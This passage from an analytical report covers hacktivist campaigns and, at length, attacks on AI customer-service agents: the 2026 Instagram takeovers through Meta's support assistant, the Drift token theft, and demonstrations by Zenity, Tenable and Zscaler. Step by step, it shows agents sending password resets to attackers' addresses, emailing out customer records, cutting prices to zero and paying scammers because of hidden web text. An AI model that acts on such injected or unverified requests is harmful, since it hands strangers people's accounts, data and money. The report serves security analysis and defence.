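| Share by the ten most active attackers | 54% of those on Russia and 40% of those on Ukraine after the invasion | 56% of those on both sides |
| Share with a message supporting either side | About 7% | About 31% |
| How long the surge lasted | About two weeks | About three weeks |

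A small number of people again carried out most of the defacements. The ten most active attackers were responsible for 55.67% of the defacements on both sides, and one person for 16.46%. Police could in principle have prevented more than half of the attacks by catching those ten people.

The messages were much more political than in the Ukraine war. Of the 1,816 defacements, 559 supported the Palestinians and one supported Israel, or 31% in total, compared with 7% in the Ukraine data. The difference is probably real, but the two samples aren't quite alike. The Ukraine data include ordinary defacements of Russian and Ukrainian sites from the two months before the invasion, which lower the share of political messages. Israeli sites had almost no such background activity.

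About three quarters of the victims were businesses with addresses ending in .co.il. The more notable ones included part of an Israeli housing association's website, one subdomain of the Israel Defense Forces and 16 subdomains of Israel's largest public college. Vu and colleagues found little evidence of successful attacks on high-profile websites. They also warn that the lopsided totals are not purely a measure of opinion, because there are far fewer Palestinian websites to attack.

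The denial-of-service data are harder to interpret. The honeypots recorded more than 3,000 attacks on Israel and about 600 on the Palestinian territories. Attacks on the Palestinian territories rose from almost zero to more than 60 on one day in November, then fell. Israel had been under steady attack for two months before the war, so the small rise there on 8 October could not be clearly linked to the fighting. Both totals were far below those of the Ukraine war, when the same honeypots recorded around 600 attacks a day.

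### Europe: thousands of incidents, few confirmed outages

*ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, the yearly report from the EU's cybersecurity agency (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), covers 4,875 incidents of all kinds that affected the EU between July 2024 and June 2025, drawn mostly from public sources. It lists at least 88 hacktivist groups that claimed attacks on organisations there.

Hacktivists carried out almost 80% of the 4,875 incidents, or about 3,900, according to *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups*, ENISA's summary of its report. Only 2% of the hacktivist incidents disrupted a service, which is about 78 disruptions in a year, or one or two a week across the EU. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA* applies the 2% to denial-of-service attacks instead, which gives about 75. If the 2% is rounded from a rate between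 1.5% and 2.5%, the number of disruptions is between roughly 60 and 100.

Other details in the report suggest a lower number. Among the five most active groups, Keymous+ and Mr Hamza were the most disruptive, causing slowdowns or outages in about 1.5% of their attacks. NoName057(16), which claimed 63% of the five groups' attacks, caused almost no confirmed outages. Together, the five groups can't have disrupted much more than half a percent of their targets. The overall rate could therefore be 2% only if the smaller groups succeeded much more often.

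However, ENISA's analysts counted only disruptions that someone had explicitly confirmed, and a town hall whose website fails for an hour has little reason to announce it. The number of incidents is also uncertain, because it includes attacks that groups merely claimed. Each invented attack adds an incident without a disruption, which makes real attacks look less effective than they were.

The 80% figure is also a weaker guide to Europe's security than it seems, because hacktivists advertise their attacks at once, whereas investigators typically document espionage six months to more than four years later. The figure depends, too, on which incidents ENISA includes. The archives in the Ukraine study recorded about 1,500 valid defacements a day worldwide, so ENISA's dataset for a whole year is about as large as three days of defacements. If ENISA had counted every defaced shop or club website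 in the EU, its percentages would be quite different.

ENISA (2026) covers the calendar year 2025, which overlaps with the previous report by six months. Denial-of-service attacks made up 51.3% of incidents, down from 76.7%, and ideological motives lay behind 57.3% of incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target*, puts the total at 8,257 incidents. The number of denial-of-service attacks therefore rose from about 3,700 to about 4,200. Their share fell because ENISA recorded many more incidents of other kinds, especially unauthorised access, which could reflect more break-ins, wider data collection or both.

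Public administration remained the most frequent target, accounting for 31.8% of incidents. Of these, 81.8% were denial-of-service attacks. That is about 2,150 attacks in a year, or half of all denial-of-service attacks in the dataset.

Criminals did more damage than hacktivists, with fewer attacks. ENISA's *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape*, the press release for its 2026 report, names ransomware as the incident type with the greatest short-term impact. Pogorelec reports that one ransomware attack on a Swedish IT supplier affected around 200 municipalities and regional authorities. That is more organisations than hacktivists are known to have disrupted across the EU in the year to June 2025.

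### Early counts from the war with Iran

Counts from the war with Iran are larger but less careful. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Cyberattacks on Israel Surged in 2026, Israeli Cyber Chief Says* (2026) reports that Israel's authorities registered about 4,800 hostile cyber incidents in June 2026, compared with about 1,600 in June 2025, when Israel was also fighting Iran. Yossi Karadi, the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, gave the figures to a German newspaper. They include incidents caused by professional state hackers and don't separate failed attempts from successful attacks.

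The security company Radware found that hacktivists aimed about one in six of their attacks at Israel in the first half of 2026, more than at any other country, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel keeps being most targeted nation by hacktivists in 2026, study reveals*. Radware sells protection against denial-of-service attacks, so it benefits when customers worry about them.

In late June, pro-Iran hackers claimed responsibility for a nationwide outage of a platform that sends emergency alerts in major US cities. Two days later, during a dangerous heatwave, they said they had also attacked the National Weather Service's website, according to Threat Beat's *With heat dome bearing down on U.S., pro-Iran hackers claim attack* (2026). The outage does not prove that the hackers caused it, and groups that exaggerate have reason to claim failures they did not cause. But if the claim is true,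 the attack on the alert platform was worse than slowing hundreds of ministry websites, because people rely on alerts when their lives are in danger.

### Mostly noise, or publicity that works?

There is strong but limited evidence that low-level campaigns do little harm. The Cambridge researchers describe the defacements and denial-of-service attacks of the Ukraine war as "trivial acts of solidarity, teenage competition, and expressive delinquency". They found little measurable sign that these attacks helped either side on the battlefield. ENISA's analysts call the overall impact of denial-of-service attacks marginal.

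An alleged sponsor of Cyber Army of Russia Reborn stopped funding its denial-of-service attacks because, he said, they caused no damage. His judgement is better evidence than an outsider's estimate because he could see what he got for his money, but he was only one sponsor.

The finding that attackers quickly lose interest applies mainly to amateurs. Many of the groups ENISA tracked also appeared after a political event and vanished within days or weeks. Anonymous VNLBN claimed at least 27 attacks on France in April and May 2025, after French announcements of support for Ukraine. NoName057(16), by contrast, attacked throughout the year and targeted Belgian electoral infrastructure seven days in a row. State employees allegedly helped run NoName057(16), so state support may do more to keep people attacking after their initial interest fades than to make each attack stronger.

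Those who take the campaigns more seriously argue that outages are the wrong measure because the groups want attention. NoName launches many attacks but causes almost no confirmed outages, which ENISA's analysts see as support for the hypothesis that it is partly running an influence operation. But weak attackers and well-defended targets would produce the same pattern. Better evidence that the groups want publicity is that they film their intrusions, exaggerate the results and time their attacks to political events.

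The Cambridge researchers partly accept this argument. They compare the defacements to graffiti and to punk protest culture, which they consider a real influence on public feeling even though it destroyed very little. They measured how far interest fell among the IT Army's own followers, but none of these studies measured whether the attacks frightened or persuaded people on the other side. Without surveys of that audience, the claim that the publicity works is plausible but unproven.

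Outage counts also leave out the harm victims suffer by defending themselves. After a denial-of-service attack, the Jerusalem Post restricted its website to users in Israel. Blocking foreign readers to stay online harms a newspaper even if its site never goes down. The IT Army claimed that Sberbank, a large Russian bank, had taken similar measures. Neither study estimated what victims spent on staff time or protection.

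The strongest reason to take the campaigns seriously is the attacks on water and energy systems. According to SecurityWeek, many publicly known attacks on industrial systems come from hacktivists or from state groups posing as hacktivists. Z-Pentest claimed to have reached the controls of energy and water facilities in Italy, Czechia, Lithuania and several other EU countries. ENISA's analysts found no reports of significant operational damage and judged that the group shared its videos to frighten people. In the United States, however, some of the intrusions that prosecutors attribute to Cyber Army of Russia Reborn caused physical damage.

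It is hard to say how common hacktivist intrusions into industrial systems are. Claimed intrusions of all kinds made up 5.1% of hacktivist incidents, or about 200 in a year. Only some of those involved industrial systems, and some of the claims may be false. ENISA's figure of 18.2% for threats to industrial systems is a less useful guide. SecurityWeek treats it as a share of all the threats observed, but it can't be a share of all 4,875 incidents, because that would mean nearly 890 attacks on industrial systems, more than all the intrusions of any kind that ENISA recorded.

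The counts can establish how long amateur enthusiasm lasted in two wars and how rarely European hacktivist attacks led to confirmed outages. They are much less useful for estimating the risk of a rare, serious attack, because a defaced hobby website and a poisoned water supply would each count as one incident.

These counts also leave out attacks that need only a trusted account. The Cambridge archives record defaced websites, and the honeypots record floods of traffic. The Syrian Electronic Army moved the stock market by posting a false message from the Associated Press's Twitter account, and neither source would have recorded it.

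## The Instagram account takeovers of spring 2026

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support agent to send password resets to their own email addresses. The Syrian Electronic Army, by contrast, had to trick Associated Press staff before it could post from the agency's Twitter account. Meta said the Instagram takeovers affected up to 20,225 people. Some of the attackers wanted short usernames to resell. On the weekend when the method became widely known, pro-Iranian posts also appeared on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official.

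### What the assistant could do on Instagram

Meta built the assistant partly in response to a long-standing complaint that people who lost their accounts could not get help. In March 2024, 41 US state attorneys general called on the company to deal with a sharp rise in account takeovers and to improve its support, according to their association, NAAG.

According to Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), the company was testing the assistant with Facebook users worldwide by December 2025. Meta also said that new account hacks had fallen by more than 30% in a year and that its systems had got better at recognising customers' usual devices and locations. Customers who had lost access could record a selfie video as extra proof of identity.

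When the worldwide rollout began on 19 March 2026, logged-in Facebook users could have the assistant reset a password or change a setting, but Meta promised the same on Instagram only "in the future". On both services, the assistant had already begun to help some users who could not log in, and the attackers posed as such users.

Meta's lawyers later called the tool "High Touch Support", an "AI-assisted" recovery system for Instagram users. Journalists who watched the attackers' videos identified the chatbot as the Meta AI support assistant. The two names probably refer to the same service, or to the assistant and the recovery system behind it.

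### Forty-five days of password resets

Meta reported the breach to state authorities on 5 June 2026. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected, a breach date of 17 April and a discovery date of 31 May. If the takeovers continued throughout those 45 days, they averaged about 450 accounts a day.

The daily numbers were probably uneven. The journalist Brian Krebs reported on his site, Krebs on Security (2026), that word of the method began to spread through several Telegram channels on 31 May. But according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), the news site 404 Media found that Telegram users had been discussing the vulnerability since March. Either those users waited weeks to use it, or Meta's count misses the earliest cases.

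In Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the company lawyer Amber Hannah wrote that Meta had counted users whose password someone had reset through the tool, who had not turned on multi-factor authentication, and whose account an unauthorised person had probably entered. She called the Nebraska figure of 37 users an upper bound because the real owners may have made some of the resets. SecurityWeek applied the same caution to the total.

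Some press reports misstate the number of accounts. Fast Company Middle East's *Hackers found a way to make Meta's AI hand over Instagram accounts*, written before the filings, put it in the hundreds. This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, which broke the news of the Maine filing, gave it as "at least 20,225", but 20,225 was the maximum.

The filings do not include the number of U.S. residents among the 20,225 victims. Maine reported 30 and Nebraska 37, or about 20 per million inhabitants across the two states. At that rate, the United States would have had roughly 6,700 victims, a third of the total. The other two thirds would have lived abroad, although in March Meta was offering login help only in selected cases in the United States and Canada. Meta may have extended the service by April, as it planned to, or these two small states may have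 had fewer victims than average.

### How a stranger could reset a password

Krebs on Security described the method based on a video that pro-Iran hackers had posted on Telegram. The method gets the attacker past several checks, each meant to make it more likely that the person asking was the account's owner.

The attacker first used a VPN, a service that disguises where an internet connection comes from, to appear to be near the account owner's home. Engadget, citing the technology site Neowin, reported that the assistant relied on location when deciding whether to help. Location is weak evidence of identity, since everyone in a town shares it and anyone can fake it with a VPN.

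The attacker then began a password reset, chose to chat with the assistant, and gave it the account's name and a new email address. The system should have compared the new address with the one on file and refused if they differed. The procedure depended on this authorization check, because a reset link is safe only if it goes to a mailbox the owner has already registered. Hannah wrote that the system "did not properly verify" the match, so it sent the reset to an address that had never belonged to the account.

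In the video, the new address received a one-time code, the attacker gave the code to the assistant, and the assistant offered to reset the password. The code did not prove who owned the account. eWeek's *Meta AI Support Exploit Hijacks Obama White House Instagram Account* reports that TechCrunch, a technology news site, confirmed that the inbox shown in the video had received the code.

In the video, the attacker asks the assistant to link a new address to the account, but Hannah, speaking for Meta, mentioned only reset links sent to the wrong place. If the assistant also added the address to the account's records, it altered the account on a stranger's unverified request, which is a worse failure than the one Meta described. The public evidence does not show whether it did.

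### Did multi-factor authentication hold?

After the reset, the attacker knew the account's new password but still had to log in. On Instagram, multi-factor authentication (which Meta calls two-factor authentication) requires a code from the owner's phone or an authenticator app. Changing the email address did not give the attacker that code, so, according to Meta's letter, attackers took over only accounts without this protection.

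Early reports contradicted this. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reported that the attackers were getting past two-factor authentication. Its main evidence was a claim by Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, that she had lost a secondary account with a four-letter username even though two-factor authentication was on.

The evidence that multi-factor authentication kept the attackers out is stronger. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers who released the video admitted that their method had failed against every account that used it. They had reason to exaggerate their success, which makes the admission more believable. On 10 June, Engadget corrected its article to say that attackers had reset the passwords of protected accounts but had not gotten into them.

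That correction also suggests how the mistake arose. An owner whose password suddenly stops working has good reason to think someone has stolen the account, even if the attacker cannot get past the next step.

The takeover of Wong's four-letter account remains unexplained. An attacker may have used another method, or Wong may have been mistaken about the settings. Meta counted only accounts without multi-factor authentication, so its figures would not include any account taken over despite having it. But one unexplained case is a poor reason to doubt a protection that the attackers said had stopped them. Krebs on Security judged that even a code sent by text message, the weakest kind Instagram offers, would probably have been enough.

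### Prompt injection, missing controls or a bug

Outside experts and Meta explained the failure differently. Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* cited experts who classified it as prompt injection.

The published requests were polite, ordinary sentences of the kind a customer with a new email address might type. They contained no hidden commands and did not try to cancel Meta's instructions. The wording varies slightly between screenshots, which suggests that the attackers did not need a carefully tuned text. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who coined the term "prompt injection", thought that the case hardly qualified as an example of it. In his view, the mistake was to connect a support bot to a system in which a single request could take over an account.

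Meta has not published the instructions it gave the assistant, so they may have forbidden sending resets to unknown addresses. In that case, the attackers did get the model to break a rule, but ordinary code should have enforced that rule.

Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, compared the assistant to a human support worker whom a caller talks into breaking the rules. He told Krebs on Security that chatbots are just as eager to help. The comparison suits attacks that rely on an invented story or pressure, but here the attackers barely had to persuade the assistant.

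Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls" and called this a failure of the basic architecture. Meta concedes that nothing stopped a reset from going to a stranger's address, which fits his description. But Westnedge may have gone too far in blaming the architecture. Hannah wrote that Meta would "fix the authentication check" before bringing the tool back, which implies that a check existed and did not work. Outsiders can't tell whether the flaw was in the design or the code unless Meta publishes the code or a fuller account.

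Meta says the tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in "a separate code path". Much of the evidence supports this. The videos show plain requests succeeding regardless of their wording, as they would if a check in ordinary code were broken. Meta's plans for the relaunch also concern the check on email addresses, and do not include retraining the model or changing its instructions.

Meta's explanation depends on the vulnerable code path being separate from the AI tool. But according to the same letter, Meta took that path out of production by disabling the tool. The path therefore seems to have existed to serve the tool, or at least to have been reachable mainly through it. Customers saw one system, which accepted an email address and sent a password reset to it. Meta also said that the tool worked as intended, which means the company intended the model to pass on whatever address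 a customer typed and relied on other software to catch a thief.

The most likely explanation combines Meta's account of the mechanism with Westnedge's complaint about its consequences. A check in ordinary code failed, and accounts without multi-factor authentication had no second barrier. Calling the episode prompt injection is misleading in practice, because it suggests that a better-trained model would have prevented it. Even a model that resisted every trick would have sent the link if it had no way to detect that the address was wrong.

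### What the agent added

The agent made the missing email check easier to exploit, though the bug would have been dangerous behind an ordinary web form too. The chat accepted requests in everyday language, so an attacker did not have to write code or study how Instagram's software handled resets, and anyone who had seen the video could copy the attack.

The assistant also made each attempt quick and easy. It worked around the clock and usually answered within seconds, and The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported that hackers could compromise an unprotected account in minutes. A large call centre could handle an average of 450 resets a day, but a thief who phones one has to wait in a queue and deal with different people, some of whom will be suspicious. The assistant applied the same faulty procedure in every conversation, so a method that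 worked once kept working.

Attackers could also automate their side of the conversation. Android Authority reported claims from users of a Telegram channel called Bugify Vault that skilled users had moved on to Telegram bots and scripts that talked to the assistant for them. Nobody has shown how many takeovers happened this way.

No employee was in the conversations to notice a pattern. Meta did not discover the problem until 31 May, the same day that instructions spread on Telegram and the defaced accounts made news. A support worker who kept receiving requests to send resets to unfamiliar addresses might have told a supervisor within days, but this is a guess. A worker whose screen did not show the address on file could have made the same error for weeks.

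Meta had other systems that might have caught the thefts. In its March announcement, the company described an AI system that stopped an account takeover after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. The Instagram thieves also changed passwords, and some edited profiles, but their VPNs hid the change of location. Meta has not said whether its detection systems flagged any of the takeovers before 31 May.

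The lack of human staff also hurt victims afterwards. *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, published by 404 Media, reports that people who had lost their accounts said they had no way to take their problem to a person. Wong regained access in five to ten minutes, according to Reuters, but a well-known researcher who once worked at Meta is not a typical customer.

Meta's layoffs of about 8,000 employees, which several articles connect to the failure, are unlikely to have caused the bug. Attackers were using it by mid-April, and Fast Company Middle East placed the layoffs in May. Fewer staff could have delayed the bug's discovery, but no published evidence shows that this happened.

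### Stolen names and a few political posts

The earliest Instagram users claimed the short usernames, often first names or the names of countries, and buyers on underground markets pay thousands of dollars for a good one. Until 2026, according to The Next Web, thieves usually had to deceive the owner, break into the owner's email or bribe phone company employees to transfer the owner's number to them. The support assistant made most of that work unnecessary.

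The Telegram account that published the video claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars. That figure comes from people advertising their own success, but the trade in stolen names is well documented. Hackers offered them for sale in the same channels that shared the method. Meta has not published a breakdown of the thefts by motive, so the share of resellers among the attackers is unknown.

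Only two accounts are documented as having been used politically. One belongs to Chief Master Sergeant John Bentivegna, the highest-ranking enlisted member of the US Space Force. It had just over 1,000 followers and normally carried updates for enlisted personnel, according to the Washington Examiner's *Space Force Instagram account hijacked with Iranian propaganda* (2026). On the evening of Sunday 31 May, it began showing posts calling for America's defeat in the war with Iran.

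One video paired the voice of "Hanoi Hannah", a North Vietnamese radio announcer who urged American soldiers to desert, with an Arabic caption warning troops to stay away from the Middle East. Another was a tribute to Ali Larijani, an Iranian security official whom Israel had killed in March. By 1 a.m. US Eastern time on Monday, the posts were gone, and Task & Purpose, a military news site, found Bentivegna's earlier posts intact.

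The other account was the Obama White House's archived Instagram page, dormant since 2017. TheWrap's *Obama’s Old White House Instagram Account Hacked* described an AI-generated image on it with a caption claiming that Shiites now controlled the White House. The attackers also got into the beauty retailer Sephora's account, but the reports mention no political message there.

It is uncertain how the attackers got into either of the two political accounts. According to The Next Web, Meta confirmed that the Obama White House account was hacked but disputed that the attackers had used the support assistant. The Space Force confirmed that its account was compromised, and Air Force Times (2026) reported that a spokesperson would not discuss who was responsible or how long they had control. The best evidence linking the support assistant to the defacements is that the Telegram account that released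 the video of the method also posted links to screenshots of the defaced pages. However, someone promoting a method can also take credit for other people's work.

The Space Force account made sense as a political target. CNN's *Hackers breach senior U.S. Space Force official's Instagram account* (2026) notes that the force had helped hamper Iran's defences when the bombing began in February. Iranian hackers had already leaked FBI director Kash Patel's old emails and photographs, and in April a group of suspected Iranian hackers had sent threatening text messages to Marines and their families.

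No published evidence connects the hackers to the Iranian state. The Washington Examiner wrote of "a systematic operation by regime-aligned hackers", but two defaced accounts among as many as 20,225 are weak evidence of that. The channel that displayed the defacements also carried boasts about the resale value of stolen names. The hackers may have been sympathisers of Iran who also sold accounts, or thieves who enjoyed the attention.

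The political effect came mostly from news coverage. A page with 1,000 followers reaches few people directly, but CNN and many other outlets described its new contents to their own audiences. The defacement required only one or two accounts whose owners would make news.

Counting defacements could also miss political uses that left no visible trace. Whoever entered an account could read its direct messages and see its owner's date of birth, phone number and linked accounts. Meta said it did not know what personal information, if any, the attackers had read. An intelligence service would have more use for a soldier's private messages than for a slogan on the soldier's page, and would have no reason to reveal that it had them. Nothing published shows that this happened, but the filings do not rule it out.

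### The fix, and takeovers reported after it

According to Meta's letter, the company acted on the day it discovered the problem. It disabled the support tool, removed the vulnerable code path and cancelled every outstanding reset link the path had produced. It required affected users to pass a security check before logging in again and told them to choose new passwords. On 1 June its spokesperson Andy Stone wrote on X that the issue "has been resolved".

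TechCrunch found that more Instagram users had lost access to their accounts on 2 June, and that people on Telegram were still selling stolen usernames and claiming that the method worked. Wong reported that someone had changed the password of Wong's main account again after Stone's statement. Bugify Vault's users claimed that Meta had only removed the "Get Support" button from the app and had left the underlying service open to anyone who could send it requests directly.

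Some of these reports probably describe the cleanup. Stone warned that people might receive password reset notices and have to answer security questions when they logged in, which a worried owner could mistake for another attack. In the days after the fix, thieves could also have sold account names they had taken before it. Many of the people claiming that the method still worked were selling accounts or hoping to impress people who sold them.

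Wong's changed password is harder to dismiss. Wong and Meta could both be partly right if Meta disabled the button shortly before it disabled the service behind it. Meta's letter to a state attorney general, signed by a company lawyer, deserves more weight than a spokesperson's post on X, and Hannah dated the shutdown to 31 May. However, nobody outside Meta has published a test showing when the service stopped accepting requests, and *this week in security* was still noting reports of new hacks in early June.

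According to the Maine listing, Meta planned to notify the people affected on 19 June, nearly three weeks after it discovered the breach. It offered them no identity theft protection. State law determines whom a company must notify and when.

Meta's shares fell by more than 5% in the first days of June, which Reuters connected with investors' worries about the company's spending on AI. Users who seek compensation in court face an obstacle from an earlier case. In January 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed the claims of Facebook users who blamed Meta for failing to protect their hacked accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026). The judge found that they had not identified a promise in Meta's terms of service that the company had broken, but allowed them to file a new complaint. Instagram users could now cite Meta's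 statement that its system failed to verify email addresses, but they would still have to show which promise this failure broke.

In June, Meta committed to fixing the email check before restoring the recovery tool, and to looking for similar faults in account recovery across its other services. It is unclear whether the tool has returned. Meta's product page lists password resets and help with regaining access among the assistant's functions, but it describes the extension to locked-out users in nearly the same words as the March 2026 announcement, so the page may be out of date.

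## Other recorded attacks on customer service, human and automated

Few published attacks on companies' AI agents resemble the Instagram takeovers. Most are demonstrations by security researchers, and in the largest real theft involving a customer service chatbot, the thieves did not need to trick the chatbot. Criminals have done far more damage by deceiving human support staff.

### Embarrassing statements

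In December 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, got the dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a new SUV for one dollar and to call the offer legally binding. The chatbot could only write text, and the dealer did not sell him the car. Screenshots of the conversation spread widely online.

Chatbots can still stray from their subject when someone words a request cleverly. Brejlová's *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery* describes a demonstration in Prague by Chema Alonso, a Spanish security researcher. The chatbot on a comics website refused his direct request for programming help. When he asked for a comic recommendation along with code to draw a cat, it wrote the code. Alonso also showed how outsiders could use such a chatbot for their own work at the company's expense. Alonso had no political aim, but the same approach could make a chatbot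 produce a political slogan.

### Customer data: the Drift token theft

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers and pass their details to sales staff. This requires standing access to the company's customer database, which often runs on Salesforce's software. Drift connects with an authentication token, a string of characters that software uses instead of a password. A thief who copies a valid token can use it without logging in.

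In 2025, an intruder stole the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software. Mandiant found that the intruder had access from March to June to an account where Drift's owner, Salesloft, stored code, The Record reported. The intruder later entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens.

The thefts from those customers ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* by Google analysts Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025). The intruder exported large amounts of data, including user details and support cases, then searched it for passwords and cloud access keys that might open further systems. A Google analyst explained in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of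 any organisation linked to Drift. The intruder also used a program to automate the theft from each organisation.

At first, Salesloft indicated that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts and told all Drift customers to treat every connected token as compromised.

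The published findings give no indication that the intruder manipulated a conversation with Drift. The agent was useful to the intruder because it held credentials for so many companies' data, and any other supplier with the same access would have been just as useful. A company can therefore test its chat agent thoroughly against prompt injection and still lose its customers' records through the agent's supplier.

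Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, The Hacker News (2025) reported in August. The extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen 1.5 billion records from 760 companies, according to Dissent (2025) in *ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks*. The group made this claim three weeks after Google's figure became public, so it only weakly confirms that figure.

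No published evidence links the theft to a state. The FBI's alert to companies, *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025), calls the thieves a criminal group and names no government. A Telegram channel with about 40,000 subscribers claimed responsibility without offering proof. Austin Larsen of Google told Krebs on Security (2025) that he saw no compelling evidence linking the theft to ShinyHunters or any other known group, and that the channel's most active members seemed to know only what the press had published. An intelligence service would have a motive to steal the same passwords and access keys, but that is not evidence that one did.

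### Customer data: a demonstration on a replica

In 2025, Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, showed how an attacker could obtain customer records just by writing to an agent. The researchers attacked their own copy of a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents, so no real customer lost data. Zenity's *AgentFlayer* describes the attack.

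The agent read incoming email and acted on it without human approval. The researchers first got it to name its documents and tools. They then emailed it a prompt injection asking for one of those documents, and the agent sent back the whole file, which had about ten rows. Another email made it use its database tool and send dozens of customer records, as many as would fit in one message.

Microsoft learned of the flaw in February 2025, rated it critical, issued a fix in April and paid Zenity $8,000. Zenity's tests suggested the fix was mainly a filter for malicious text, which attackers could get past by rewording their requests. Zenity advises companies to let only approved email addresses trigger an agent. That works for an agent that serves a few known partners, but a support agent has to accept email from strangers, so it needs an authorization check that limits each sender to their own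 records.

The researchers also found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet, according to *Pwn the Enterprise*. Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, reported that all of them were wide open to similar attacks, but the researchers have not published tests of all 3,500.

### Money and access

In the Instagram case, attackers got control of accounts, but researchers have shown that agents can also give away money. In December 2025, the security company Tenable demonstrated an attack on a travel-booking agent made with Copilot Studio. The agent could edit prices, and a typed instruction made it cut one from $1,000 to zero.

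In July 2026, the security company Zscaler reported a real payment scam that targeted agents that browse the web for their users, not customer service agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website posing as documentation for a software package. Its creators had filled it with search terms so that it would appear high in search results. Text hidden from human readers instructed agents to fix an error by buying a three-dollar licence. The same person or group ran ten code repositories that linked to similar sites.

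Zscaler then built its own agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and tested it on the site with 26 language models, using no real money. Four models made the payment: two versions of Meta's Llama, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second fake site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two models accepted it as genuine under some conditions, but none did when the researchers also supplied the real site for comparison.

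Zscaler overstated this by calling it "measurable real-world impact". The scam site was real, but the agents that paid were Zscaler's own, and its analysts did not identify anyone who had lost money through an agent. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site asked for, so the money may have come from earlier scams. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's public database of AI incidents, lists the case as one that caused financial losses.

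Better evidence that live customer service agents have such flaws comes from bug bounties, the rewards companies pay to researchers who report security problems. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) reports that Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bounty platform Intigriti, earned more than $50,000 within a few weekends for flaws in AI customer service systems. Some agents disclosed private information, and others acted on a customer's account at somebody else's request. Many of the flaws were in how the surrounding software checked who was writing, as in the Instagram case. De Ceukelaire also warns against relying on employees to approve an agent's actions, because an attacker may be able to control what the employee sees.

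### Deceiving human staff

The FBI says callers posing as IT support staff have been phoning companies' call centres since October 2024. They pretended to be fixing a connection problem and persuaded employees to give them passwords and login codes, or to approve a malicious application that could copy the customer database. Krebs on Security links this campaign to breaches at Adidas, Allianz Life and Qantas. The same callers stole data from one of Google's Salesforce databases.

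In April 2025, attackers got into the systems of the British retailer Marks & Spencer by impersonating someone with legitimate access. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that their way in had involved another company. According to press reports, they persuaded help-desk staff to reset a password. Marks & Spencer stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks and estimated the damage to its profits at about £300 million.

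An error by a support worker also enabled the Iranian Cyber Army's attack on the search engine Baidu in 2010. According to Baidu's lawsuit against Register.com, the company that held its address records, an intruder opened an online chat with a support worker and asked to change the email address on Baidu's account. The worker sent a security code to the address on file. The intruder could not read that mailbox and typed a made-up code, and the worker changed the address without comparing the two codes. In 2026, Meta's software failed to make a similar comparison.

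### Is an agent easier to deceive than a person?

Neither the companies nor the attackers have published how many attempts failed, so this comparison relies on reasoning from the cases above.

| | Human help desk | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | The caller's time, and often research into the person they impersonate | Little more than typing a message |
| Attempts at the same time | Limited by the number of callers and of staff on duty | Limited mainly by caps the company sets |
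| Consistency | Varies from one employee to the next | A flaw in the software affects every conversation |
| Chance of suspicion | Any employee may become suspicious and warn colleagues | Depends on automatic monitoring and on staff who read the records |

Attacking an automated agent takes little effort, which matters most to an attacker who wants many small gains, such as Instagram usernames. A help-desk employee may control access to a company's whole network, so it can be worthwhile for a criminal to spend days preparing one call. A group that wants publicity needs only one well-known account, but if each attempt takes almost no effort, it can try hundreds of accounts and publicise whichever one it takes over. The difference in effort between attacking agents and employees may shrink, because attackers can use synthetic voices to make phone calls.

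Consistency helps defenders as well as attackers. Meta could stop the thefts by disabling one tool, and Microsoft's filter protected every Copilot Studio agent from the particular emails Zenity used. The FBI's advice for call centres includes training employees to recognise such callers, but training takes longer and never works on everyone. A caller can also keep phoning until someone careless answers. Repeated attempts may work against an agent too if the decision depends on the model's judgement, since a model can respond differently to the same request.

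An AI agent's clearest disadvantage compared with human staff is that it is less likely to become suspicious, but people are fooled too. The fake IT callers deceived employees at one large company after another. A chat agent does leave a complete written record of each conversation, which investigators can search for repeated patterns. This helps only if someone looks at the record, and Meta took 45 days to discover the Instagram thefts.

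### Political hijackings and missing reports

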